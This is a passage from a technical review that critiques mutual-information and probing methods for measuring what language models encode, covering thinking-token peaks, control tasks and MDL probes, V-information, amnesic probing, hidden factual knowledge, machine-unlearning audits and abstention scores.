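However, the proof defines pₑ as the error of an ideal reader who sees the hidden vectors and picks the most probable answer. A model's own error can be much higher. Model 2 in the four-question example always gives the wrong answer, but its activations identify the right one. The bracket is zero, so the bound gives an error of zero, even though the model's error is 100%. The other theorem, a lower bound, does apply to the model's own answers. It shows that a model with little information about the answers must make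 mistakes, but it doesn't show that a model with a lot of information will avoid them.

The theorems also don't explain why peaks should matter. If the first hidden vector already identifies the question, and each question has one correct answer, the total information is at its maximum before the model writes "Wait", and no later token can add to it.

### What happens without the thinking tokens

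To test whether the thinking tokens matter, Qian and colleagues set their probabilities to zero so that the models could not write them. Accuracy on several sets of mathematics problems fell markedly, while blocking the same number of other tokens, chosen at random, had little effect. The fall was uneven, perhaps partly because a model that can't write "Wait" may write "But wait" instead.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports a nearly opposite result. In its experiment, penalising eight expressions, including "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and "but", hardly changed accuracy on the MATH500 problems at any level of difficulty and shortened responses by about 1,000 tokens. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) likewise proposes blocking words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm", and describes the resulting performance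 as acceptable.

The choice of words may explain the conflict. Qian and colleagues' thinking tokens include "So", "Let", "If", "Then" and "To", which are hard to avoid in a mathematical argument. Blocking them might harm a model even if their hidden vectors had nothing to do with the answer. Most tokens in a large vocabulary rarely appear in such arguments, so blocking a random selection is a weak control. A better control would block equally common words that don't occur at mutual information peaks.

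Qian and colleagues also used the tokens to improve accuracy. Whenever a model wrote a thinking token, they passed the hidden vector through the same layer a second time. This raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on a set of hard competition problems by a relative 20%. The correct answer isn't available when a model is in use, so the method relies on a list of words drawn up beforehand. The improvement is therefore evidence about those words and doesn't show whether HSIC measures what the model knows.

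### Peaks that move with the bandwidth

*Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (Yauw, Kou and Yang, 2026) repeated the measurement on three of the six models and extended it to code, logic and common-sense questions. The table shows how the share of problems with at least one peak depended on σ for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Bandwidth σ | Mathematics | Code | Logic | Common sense |
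|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 89.5% | 41.5% | 46.5% |
| 25 | 52% | 91% | 0% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 62.5% | 94% | 0% | 4% |
| 100 | 82.5% | 100% | 22% | 22% |
| 200 | 94% | 100% | 60.5% | 88% |

The location of the peaks changed too. In mathematics and code, they fell mostly on punctuation and spaces when the bandwidth σ was 25 or less, and on words such as "So" and "Let" when it was 100 or more. Yauw and colleagues consider the results for mathematics and code robust because some peaks appear at every bandwidth. But the original finding, that peaks occur at thinking tokens, holds for only part of the bandwidth range.

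The peaks also changed from one response to the next. Yauw and colleagues had each model answer 200 mathematics problems three times with different random seeds, then divided the number of peaks common to all three responses by the number that occurred in any of them. This ratio averaged 0.23 and 0.28 for the two Qwen models and 0.09 for Llama. Some of this instability is expected because the responses are worded differently. But the most stable peak for each model was just its usual opening token ("First", "Okay" or a line break). Problems that a model solved all three times did not have significantly more stable peaks than the others.

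Yauw and colleagues nevertheless argue that the number of peaks indicates the quality of reasoning, with fewer peaks on problems that a model "genuinely" solves than on those it solves by luck. Their own counts seem to show the opposite. A problem counts as genuinely solved only if the model gives three correct responses that all share at least one peak. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, 106 of the 200 problems had no peaks in any response, so none of these can be genuine. At most 12 of them are problems the model never solved, so at least 94 of the 120 "lucky" problems had no peaks.

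A more basic problem is the sample size. Qian and colleagues plot a curve for a single response, where each point has one hidden vector and one answer vector. The HSIC formula gives zero divided by zero for a single pair, and they do not state what n was. Yauw and colleagues, who follow the same implementation, use 512 entries of each final-layer vector, which suggests that the entries may serve as the sample. If so, a peak would mean that the two vectors have related patterns of entries. It would not show how much uncertainty about the answers h removes across many questions.

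### Comparing codes instead of activations

*Internal Planning in Language Models* keeps mutual information but replaces the activations. The question is how far ahead a model plans, so the two variables are blocks of hidden states, such as those for the prompt and those for a later part of the response. Neither variable is the true answer. Direct estimates between such large blocks would be too noisy, so a separate neural network first reduces each block to one code from a fixed list:

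1. An encoder compresses the block to a short vector.
2. The program replaces this vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook of K vectors. The number of that entry is the code.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original block from the entry. Training the encoder, codebook and decoder together makes the codes keep the main features of the block.
4. After training, the program counts how often each pair of codes occurs in the dataset and puts the frequencies into the formula for mutual information.

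Tutek and Šnajder (2020) had used a simpler version of this idea on text classifiers in *Staying True to Your Word*. They sorted the vectors for words before and after processing into 1,000 clusters each, then used the cluster labels to estimate how much of the original word a hidden state retains. Both methods use bins that adapt to the data instead of dividing each neuron's range evenly.

By the data processing inequality, two codes can't share more information than the blocks they stand for. They also can't share more than log₂ K bits, so the result depends on the codebook size K, which the researchers chose. Estimating the shared information from counts adds an upward error. For two unrelated blocks with 100 codes each, 100,000 pairs would give an estimate of about 0.05 nats on average, although the true value is zero. The paper examines this error and includes a corrected estimator.

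For these reasons, the paper divides each value by the largest one in the same experiment and compares only the resulting ratios. A score of 1 in one experiment could therefore represent much less information than a score of 0.5 in another. Under this measure, planning reached further ahead in tasks that required it, such as finding a path, than in tasks where the next token depended mainly on local grammar. The models' states also retained information about correct continuations that the models did not write.

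Such rankings avoid many of the problems with absolute values, but they still depend on the codes. If the codes preserve one block better than another, the ranking could change even though the underlying mutual information is the same. The encoder keeps whatever helps to rebuild the activations, which may not include a small feature that matters for planning, so a low score doesn't show that a model isn't planning.

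### A critic between successive layers

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Semantic Emergence in Language Models*, estimate mutual information between the activations themselves. Their two variables are the hidden states of successive layers, and they measure them in two ways. One measurement uses the last token of a whole sequence, and the other uses each token fed to the model alone. Their score, "information emergence", is the difference:

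E = I(next layer; layer) for the whole sequence − average I(next layer; layer) for single tokens

A positive score supposedly shows that the layer extracts meaning from the combination of tokens. Chen and colleagues estimate both terms with MINE, the critic-based method, using at least 300,000 sequences at a time. They tested GPT-2, Gemma and OpenLlama models with up to 3 billion parameters.

The true value of E has little to do with meaning. One of their datasets consists of all 303,600 ordered lists of four different countries out of 25. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that, for almost all weights, different texts give different hidden states. The state at the last position then identifies the whole list in both layers, except at the input to the first layer, which contains only the last token. The first term is therefore log₂ 303,600, or 18.2 bits. A single country carries log₂ 25, or 4.6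 bits, so E is 13.6 bits for every model, including one with random weights.

This also offers a simpler explanation for one of the paper's main findings. In ordinary sentences the score rose with every token, but in the lists it rose only when a new item appeared. Each new word in a sentence usually adds some entropy to the text so far. In a list, a new country adds between 4.5 and 4.6 bits, and the comma after it adds none because it is always there. The true mutual information would follow this pattern even if the model had learned nothing.

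Another problem with the estimates is that each list occurs only once, so MINE's shuffled pairs never match by accident. A critic that had learned to recognise matching states could raise the scores of true pairs without limit, and the estimate would rise with them. The estimate would then depend on the critic's size and how long it was trained.

Chen and colleagues report that the score rises with model size and interpret this as a greater ability to extract meaning. Since the true value is the same for every model, the increase more likely reflects how easily the critic can match the states of one layer with those of the next. Although the score is in bits, it isn't reliable as an absolute value, and even the order in which it ranks models may reflect how well the critic did on each.

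## Probes and interventions: information that the model can use

Several of the measurements in trained networks may have reflected how easily an estimator could extract information rather than how much the representations contained. Researchers who use probes have debated this distinction for years. A probe is a small model that learns to predict a property z, such as a word's part of speech, from the hidden representation h. The entropy H(z) minus the probe's loss on new examples is a lower bound on I(h;z), so a better probe gives a tighter bound.

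In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex. They tested BERT, a 2018 language model that gives each word a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence. In their English data, the part-of-speech tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits, and the best of 50 probes had a loss of 0.23 bits. BERT's vectors therefore hold at least 3.4 bits about the tags, or 94% of the total.

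### A perfect probe measures the text

The same paper shows that we can learn little about BERT from this number. The paper assumes that different sentences always give different vectors, which Nikolaou and colleagues later proved for almost all weights in language models that generate text. Under this assumption, I(h;z) equals the information about z in the sentence itself. A perfect probe would therefore measure how far English sentences determine their own grammar, and would return the same number for BERT as for an untrained network.

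Subtracting a baseline doesn't solve the problem. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. With perfect probes, the difference would be the information that context adds to the word, which is again a fact about language. The measured difference was 0.16 bits in English and −0.13 bits in Turkish. The true difference can't be negative, because BERT's vector identifies the word and so holds everything that fastText's does. The information must have been harder for the Turkish probe to extract from BERT. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the field should define "ease of extraction" and measure that instead.

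The argument also applies to facts. *What Has Been Enhanced in my Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model?* (Hou, Fu and Sachan, 2022) defines a model's factual knowledge as the mutual information between its vectors for entities (people, places and things) and the facts about them in a database. But if every entity has its own vector, this mutual information is already at its maximum for any model, so teaching the model more facts can't raise it.

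### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had already asked whether a successful probe reveals something about the representation or has just learned the task itself. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always be tagged as an adverb. Because the tags are random, a probe can only succeed by memorising the tag for each word. The probe's "selectivity" is its accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random ones.

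They tested ELMo, another language model from 2018, with 45 part-of-speech tags. A linear probe, which is a single matrix followed by softmax, scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its success on the real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 neurons lowered the random score to 80.6% but the real score by only 0.1 points. Subtracting the random score from the real one, which gives the probe's selectivity, can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second, but the second had higher selectivity, 31.4 points compared with 26.0.

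Mutual information can't distinguish the real tags from the random ones in this way, because h identifies the word and the word determines its random tag.

Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity rewards probes for being bad at memorising, although learning words is partly memorisation. The objection is fair if the goal is to estimate I(h;z), but Hewitt and Liang wanted to know how h is organised. Control tasks are still used. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning will lead to a right answer when copied into another run. Earlier states lead to right answers more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To control for this, the paper shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 of its main probes beat this control.

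### Counting the cost of the probe

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, count how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. One of their two methods works as follows:

1. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without any prediction.
2. Both sides train the same probe on these labels.
3. The sender uses the probe to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability q costs −log₂ q bits.
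4. Both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until the receiver has all the labels.

If a simple rule connects h to z, the probe learns it early and the remaining labels take few bits to send. If the probe has to memorise, the early blocks take many bits. The table shows the results for ELMo with a two-hidden-layer probe. Layer 0 represents each word without its context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Message length, real tags | Message length, random tags |
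|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173,000 bits | 302,000 bits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96,000 bits | 515,000 bits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115,000 bits | 717,000 bits |

At layer 1, the accuracies on the real and random tags differ by less than 6 points, but the random tags take over five times as many bits to send. The real tags take fewer bits at layer 1 than at layer 0, while the random tags take more. ELMo's processing therefore makes grammar easier to read and word identity harder. Voita and Titov also found that message lengths stayed stable across ten probe designs, while accuracies did not.

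The saving in bits can't exceed the mutual information on average, so the method still gives a lower bound. The bound is deliberately loose because the method also counts the bits needed to learn the rule.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the reader into the definition. Let V be a family of permitted readers, such as all linear probes. Each reader f takes h and returns a probability for every value of z. The remaining uncertainty is the loss of the best reader in the family,

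H_V(z|h) = lowest average of −log f[h](z) over all f in V

and H_V(z) is the lowest loss without seeing h. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(h→z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z|h)

The family V must allow readers to ignore h, so that the difference is never negative. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. V-information is written with an arrow because its value can differ between the two directions. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard.

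Unlike mutual information, V-information can increase through computation. Suppose that h consists of two random bits, a and b, and z is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. I(h;z) is 1 bit. A linear reader does no better than guessing, because neither bit alone gives any information about z, so I_V(h→z) is 0. If the next layer computes |a − b|, a linear reader can use the result, and I_V rises to 1 bit. This increase violates the data processing inequality and resolves Pimentel and colleagues' puzzle. The sentence and h have the same mutual information with the grammar, but a network can make more of that information usable.

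V-information is also easier to estimate. If every log-probability in the family stays between −B and B, then with probability 1 − 2δ the error from N samples is at most

4R + 2B √( 2 ln(1/δ) / N )

where R measures how well the family can fit random noise. With B at 4.6 nats and 10,000 samples, the second term is 0.30 nats at 99% confidence. For simple families, R also shrinks as 1/√N. This doesn't conflict with the limit that McAllester and Stratos proved, because the target is only what the chosen readers can extract.

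For the model that permutes its answers and is always wrong, V-information depends on V, the set of allowed readers. If V includes linear probes, a probe trained on the model's activations can learn that the state leading to "B" goes with the correct answer A, so the V-information is 2 bits, the same as for the model that is always right. If V contains only the model's own output layer and readers that ignore h, the V-information is 0, because the output layer gives the correct answer a probability near zero and ignoring h predicts better. The model that is always right, if it is also confident, still gets nearly 2 bits. With this second V, however, V-information is just H(y) minus the model's ordinary test loss, or zero if that is negative. Anyone proposing a gate based on V-information would therefore need to justify the choice of readers as well as the threshold.

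### Removing what a probe finds

Even if a simple probe can read z from h, the network may make no use of it. To find out, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties from BERT's last layer and checked whether BERT could still predict words:

1. Train a linear probe to predict z from h.
2. Delete from h the directions that the probe relied on.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.
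4. Pass the edited vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer.

Deleting any directions from h may make BERT's predictions worse, so as a control they also deleted the same number of random directions. The vectors have 768 dimensions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random deletion |
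|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 90% (13%) | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92% (32%) | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of name | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% (59%) | 22 | 94% | 94% |

A probe can detect where phrases start and end, but removing this information did not harm word prediction. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered prediction accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 for removing random directions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the loss in prediction accuracy. Six is a small sample, but the phrase-boundary result is enough to show that a successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information.

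The result for grammatical relations is less convincing, because deleting 738 random directions was nearly as harmful. Elazar and colleagues also gave the property back as an extra input and retrained the final layer. Word accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but reached only 74% for grammatical relations, so deleting grammatical relations had removed other information too.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) addresses this weakness. It first reproduces the overall pattern of the original results, then replaces the repeated deletions with more precise methods. Mean projection removes the directions that separate the average vectors of the classes. LEACE makes the smallest change to h that prevents linear probes from detecting the property. For the 41 grammatical relations, LEACE removes at most 40 directions instead of 738.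 Deleting 36 random directions lowered BERT's performance by only 0.25 points in the original experiment, so a large fall after a removal of this size would be strong evidence that the property, or something closely correlated with it, matters.

These methods remove only the information that a linear probe can detect. The edited vectors would still differ between almost any two sentences, so I(h;z) would hardly change even when word accuracy fell by 32 points. Mutual information is therefore a poor guide to whether an intervention has worked. The limit to linear information may also explain an apparent conflict with Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021). They argue mathematically in *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* that removing linguistic information must harm word prediction, and that the harm is greater if the property depends strongly on the text. BERT could still hold phrase boundaries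 in a non-linear form after the edit. Elazar and colleagues suggest instead that BERT uses them in earlier layers.

An intervention can also change a property instead of removing it. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes properties that should affect the next word from those that shouldn't. In "the keys to the cabinet", changing "keys" from plural to singular in the hidden state should change the verb that follows, but making "cabinet" plural should not. Comparing the two edits tests whether an edit affects only what it should.

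### Facts that a model almost never states

The gap between stored and expressed information matters most for the true answer, y. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models hold facts that they don't express. They used roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from each model and generated one more by greedy decoding. Another language model marked the answers. For 64% of the questions, the listed correct answer never came up, so the researchers added it by hand.

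The paper defines knowledge of a fact as the share of answer pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct answer scores higher. "External" scores use only the model's token probabilities, either for producing the answer or for replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The "internal" score comes from a linear probe applied to the hidden state for the question and answer together. The probe was trained on questions separate from the test questions.

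The probe ranked answers better than every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. For example, Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 as the maker of the Volvo B58, a bus (BMW makes an engine called the B58). The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first, though Gemma never gave that answer.

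Accuracy and I(y;ŷ), the mutual information between the true answer and the prediction, would count such facts as missing because the only model data they use are its answers. I(h;ŷ) wouldn't reveal them either, because it doesn't involve the true answer. A low score on any of these measures is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent from h, which matters when checking that a model lacks dangerous knowledge. On the other hand, information that a probe can find may be of little practical use. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly, and letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to only 23.7%. When correct answers missing from the samples were added by hand, the probe reached 32.0%.

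### How much of the gap requires access to activations

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most hidden knowledge is already visible in the output probabilities. They asked a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and the model answered yes every time. Its answers have zero entropy, so I(h;ŷ) and I(y;ŷ) are both zero. Yet a linear probe gave a valid conclusion a higher score than an invalid one 96% of the time, even for types of argument not in the probe's training data.

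Subtracting the model's score for "no" from its score for "yes" achieved 89% on the same test, without a probe. The difference was higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, but it was positive for both, so the model always chose "yes". Adjusting one number, the cut-off for choosing "yes", raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the output scores shrank from 7.6 percentage points to 0.8.

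A misplaced cut-off can't fully explain Gekhman and colleagues' results, because they compare answers to the same question, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change the ranking. But Villuri and colleagues raise a second objection that could apply. When models wrote out their own conclusions, ten features of the visible text, such as length and format, predicted correctness better than a probe did. A probe that scores complete answers might rely on similar features. Gekhman and colleagues' answers are short names, which vary less in these ways, and a baseline given only the names would directly test how much the text alone predicts.

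It is also uncertain whether such probes detect truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) corrupted hidden states at each layer to see which ones a model relied on. Wrong answers based on strong associations used much the same internal pathways as correct ones. The paper concludes that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something, not whether it is right. *LUMOS* (2026) adds that studies of this gap rarely check what a model saw during training, which makes it hard to tell a stored fact from a good guess.

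The strongest support for hidden factual knowledge in larger models comes from a study that doesn't use activations. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as "encoded" if the model can supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it, and as "known" if the model can also answer differently worded questions about it in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without extended reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. When allowed to reason first, models recalled 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly.

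Calderon and colleagues suggest that knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internals may just need the right prompt. If so, a test that uses only outputs could find much of this knowledge, but it would have to vary the wording and direction of its questions and let the model reason. Such a test would be most likely to miss rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages, but could directly recall only 63.3% of those it had encoded.

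## Mutual information as a pass mark for unlearning and for answering

A model that never states a fact may still hold it, which matters when a developer has promised to delete that fact. European data protection law, for example, gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen training data from a finished model. Retraining from scratch without the data is certain to work but expensive, so most methods adjust the existing model instead. Several research groups test whether the result is good enough by estimating the information left in the hidden layers. Others estimate the mutual information between a model's answers to decide whether it should answer a question.

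### Forgetting a class by changing one layer

Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*, showed how easily a model can pass tests of its outputs. They took an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and made it "forget" one class by retraining only the final layer, leaving every earlier layer unchanged. They trained that layer to copy the original outputs with the forgotten class's score set to minus infinity, which took 6.2 seconds. The retrained model beat five published methods on a membership inference attack, which uses a model's outputs to infer whether an image was in the training data.

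Jeon and colleagues then gave several unlearned models a new final layer and trained it on 2% of the data. For three published unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten class returned to more than 82%. A model retrained from scratch without the class reached at most 41%, which is better than chance because features learned from the other nine classes also help to recognise the tenth. An audit should therefore compare an unlearned model with a retrained one rather than with zero.

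### The information difference index

Let z be 1 if an image belongs to the class to be forgotten and 0 otherwise. Jeon and colleagues estimate I(h;z) at each layer ℓ of the unlearned model (I_u), the retrained model (I_r) and the original (I_o). Their information difference index is

IDI = Σ [I_u(ℓ) − I_r(ℓ)] ÷ Σ [I_o(ℓ) − I_r(ℓ)]

The index is 0 for a model that matches the retrained one and 1 for a model that has lost nothing. Suppose the original model has 0.30 and 0.28 nats at two layers, and the retrained model has 0.20 and 0.10. An unlearned model with 0.25 and 0.19 nats has an index of 0.14 / 0.28, or 0.5. Because the index adds up differences across layers, opposite errors can cancel. A model with 0.26 and 0.04 nats would score 0, although its first layer retains too much.

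The estimator is InfoNCE. For each layer, the critic feeds the activations through a fresh copy of the layers above and compares the result with one of two learned vectors, one for each value of z. Since z has only two values, I(h;z) is at most 1 bit, so the InfoNCE ceiling doesn't matter. Jeon and colleagues used only the last two or three blocks of layers, because the original and retrained models hardly differ in the earlier blocks.

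They tested 12 methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, a set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The table shows some of the results for removing five ImageNet classes. The third column gives the share of forgotten images that the attack classified as training data. This share should be close to the retrained model's.

| Method | Accuracy on forgotten classes | Judged to be training data | Test accuracy | IDI |
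|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained from scratch | 0% | 9.4% | 75.9% | 0 |
| COLA (Jeon and colleagues' own method) | 0% | 10.0% | 76.2% | 0.040 |
| SCRUB (pushes the model away from its old outputs) | 0.7% | 7.4% | 76.5% | 0.517 |
| CF-5 (fine-tunes the last five layers) | 0% | 10.2% | 74.2% | 0.701 |
| RL (trains on random labels) | 0.04% | 0.2% | 75.2% | 1.002 |
| EU-10 (retrains the last ten layers) | 0% | 16.7% | 65.8% | −0.051 |

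CF-5 and SCRUB come close to the retrained model on the output tests but keep more than half of the information gap. EU-10 has an index near zero, but its test accuracy is ten points lower. Jeon and colleagues warn against using the index alone because a model can also get a low value by losing information in general.

### What the index measures

With exact mutual information, the index would probably be undefined. If different images always give different activations, the activations determine whether an image belongs to the forgotten class. I(h;z) then equals H(z) in all three models, and the index is zero divided by zero. ReLU neurons can give the same output for different inputs, but two photographs will rarely have exactly the same activations across a whole layer.

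The index works because the critics are imperfect. Each critic has a fixed design and training budget, so the estimates reflect usable information, meaning the information that critic can extract. Jeon and colleagues also scored a network with random weights, which got −1.281 on CIFAR-10 and −2.955 on CIFAR-100. Random weights don't erase an image, so they more likely make the forgotten class hard for the critic to find than remove the information about it. Jeon and colleagues had expected such a network to have no information about the class. Usable information may be the better target for a privacy audit, because an attacker's ability to extract information is also limited, but a pass then means only that this particular critic found little.

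The index is of limited practical use because it requires a retrained model. Retraining on ImageNet took 44 hours, compared with under three for COLA, and a developer who has the retrained model doesn't need the unlearned one. The index is therefore mainly useful for comparing methods on benchmarks. When no retrained model exists, Jeon and colleagues suggest using another unlearned model as the reference. This preserves the ranking of the methods but moves the zero point. On CIFAR-10, SCRUB scores −0.056 against the retrained model and 0.217 against EU-10, so with a pass mark of 0.1 it would pass against the retrained model and fail against EU-10.

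### Larger tests and a range of retrained models

Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, object that the index still requires training a classifier on labels, and that removing five ImageNet classes is too small a test. They propose centered kernel alignment (CKA), which needs no training or labels and, much as HSIC does, compares two networks' patterns of similarity between inputs. After they removed 100 classes, every unlearning method they tested left a model more similar to the original than to the retrained one.

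*Erase at the Core* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2026) applied both measures to the removal of 100 ImageNet classes. COLA's index was 0.867, up from 0.040 with five classes, while Lee and colleagues' own method scored 0.051. On CKA, where 100 means identical to the original, their model scored 39 and the retrained model 86, so their method changed the network far more than retraining did. They count a low CKA as a success, which is hard to justify if the goal is to match retraining. Random labelling reduced CKA to 3 and accuracy on the remaining classes to 10%, yet its index was still 0.508, so it evidently disrupted the network without removing all the information.

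Models retrained with different random seeds also differ from each other, and an audit that uses only one as its reference can't account for this. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) therefore trained ten. They resampled these models 10,000 times to estimate the normal range of CKA between retrained models, and counted how often an unlearned model fell outside it. A rate of at least 95% counts as a detected mismatch, a rate of at most 5% as no sign of one, and anything in between as inconclusive. They state that falling inside the range does not certify forgetting.

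On the forgotten images, another retrained model had an average CKA of 0.80 with the ten retrained models, compared with 0.58 for the original model and 0.52 for SCRUB. By this measure, SCRUB made the model less similar to a retrained one, although SCRUB's information difference index on CIFAR-10 was close to zero. The two audits can therefore lead to different conclusions about whether the same method works.

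### An audit of language models

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, carried the approach over to language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One of their two benchmarks, TOFU, consists of facts about 200 invented authors, some of whom the model must forget. The variable z records whether a text belongs to the part to be forgotten. The audit splits the original model's information about z into two parts:

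I(h_original; z) = unlearned knowledge + residual knowledge

Residual knowledge is the part that the unlearned model shares. To estimate it, Goel and colleagues train one linear probe on each model's final layer and require the two probes to make the same predictions. Their estimate is H(z) minus the probes' average loss. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. "Forget quality" measures how closely a model's outputs match those of a retrained one. The last column is the sum of the two parts.

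| Unlearning method | Forget quality | Unlearned (bits) | Residual (bits) | Sum (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retrained | 1.00 | – | 0.002 | – |

SimNPO and RMU have almost the same forget quality, but SimNPO leaves nearly twice as much residual knowledge. Residual knowledge also correlated with the success of two attacks that restore forgotten material. For Llama, the correlations were 0.60 and 0.45, compared with 0.41 and 0.24 for a membership inference attack.

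The sum is the original model's information about z, which doesn't depend on later changes to the model. It should therefore be the same in every row, but it ranges from 0.63 to 0.89 bits. This 0.26-bit spread is nearly as large as the difference in residual knowledge between the best and worst methods.

Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is a lower bound, and argue that this suits an audit because a high score is then enough to fail a model. They also suggest that a score near zero might certify unlearning, but a lower bound can't show that the true value is near zero. For example, if the retrained model's activations differ for every text, as Nikolaou and colleagues' result implies, they still determine z, so the 0.002 bits show only that linear probes find almost no information about it.

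The same probes can also decide whether a model should answer. If they give a query probabilities p₁ and p₂ of belonging to the forgotten data, the risk score is

½ (p₁ + p₂) × (1 − |p₁ − p₂|)

A query with probabilities of 0.92 and 0.85 scores 0.82. A query with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.17, whose answer the unlearned model seems to have lost, scores 0.12. Refusing high-risk queries raised RMU's forget quality from 0.72 to 0.83 and lowered its general usefulness from 0.51 to 0.49.

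### Mutual information between two answers

Yadkori and colleagues (2024) proposed deciding when a model should abstain by comparing its outputs with each other, without reading its hidden states. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the method as a measure of how sensitive a model's answers are to earlier context. In its simplest form, the method samples an answer, ŷ₁, then repeats the question with ŷ₁ in the prompt and samples a second answer, ŷ₂. The score is the mutual information between the two answers, I(ŷ₁;ŷ₂).

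The score I(ŷ₁;ŷ₂) is meant to separate ignorance from ambiguity. If the question is to name a princess in the film *Frozen*, a model that has learned both names might answer "Elsa" half the time and "Anna" half the time, whichever name the prompt already contains. The entropy of its answers is 1 bit, but I(ŷ₁;ŷ₂) is 0. If the question is where an actor was born, a model that is guessing between two towns might repeat the town in the prompt 90% of the time. The entropy is again 1 bit, but the mutual information is 0.53 bits. The score averages over repeated samples, so it can be computed for a single question, unlike I(h;y).

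The method assumes that if a model can give several right answers, showing it one of them won't affect its response. If the model instead always names the princess it wasn't shown, I(ŷ₁;ŷ₂) is one bit, even though it can give both right answers. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, so the method would let it answer.

Another difficulty is that small samples inflate the estimate. If two unrelated answers each have four equally likely values, counting ten pairs gives an average estimate of about 0.5 nats, although the true value is zero. Without a correction, a low cut-off would make the model refuse questions it could answer.

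### Setting the cut-off from marked questions

In a separate paper, *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) show how to choose a cut-off with a guarantee. Their own score counts how many sampled answers agree, but the procedure would also work with mutual information if its sign were reversed. It needs n questions with known answers. For each possible cut-off λ, let L(λ) be the share of these questions that the model would answer wrongly instead of abstaining. The procedure picks the lowest λ for which

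n/(n+1) · L(λ) + 1/(n+1) ≤ α

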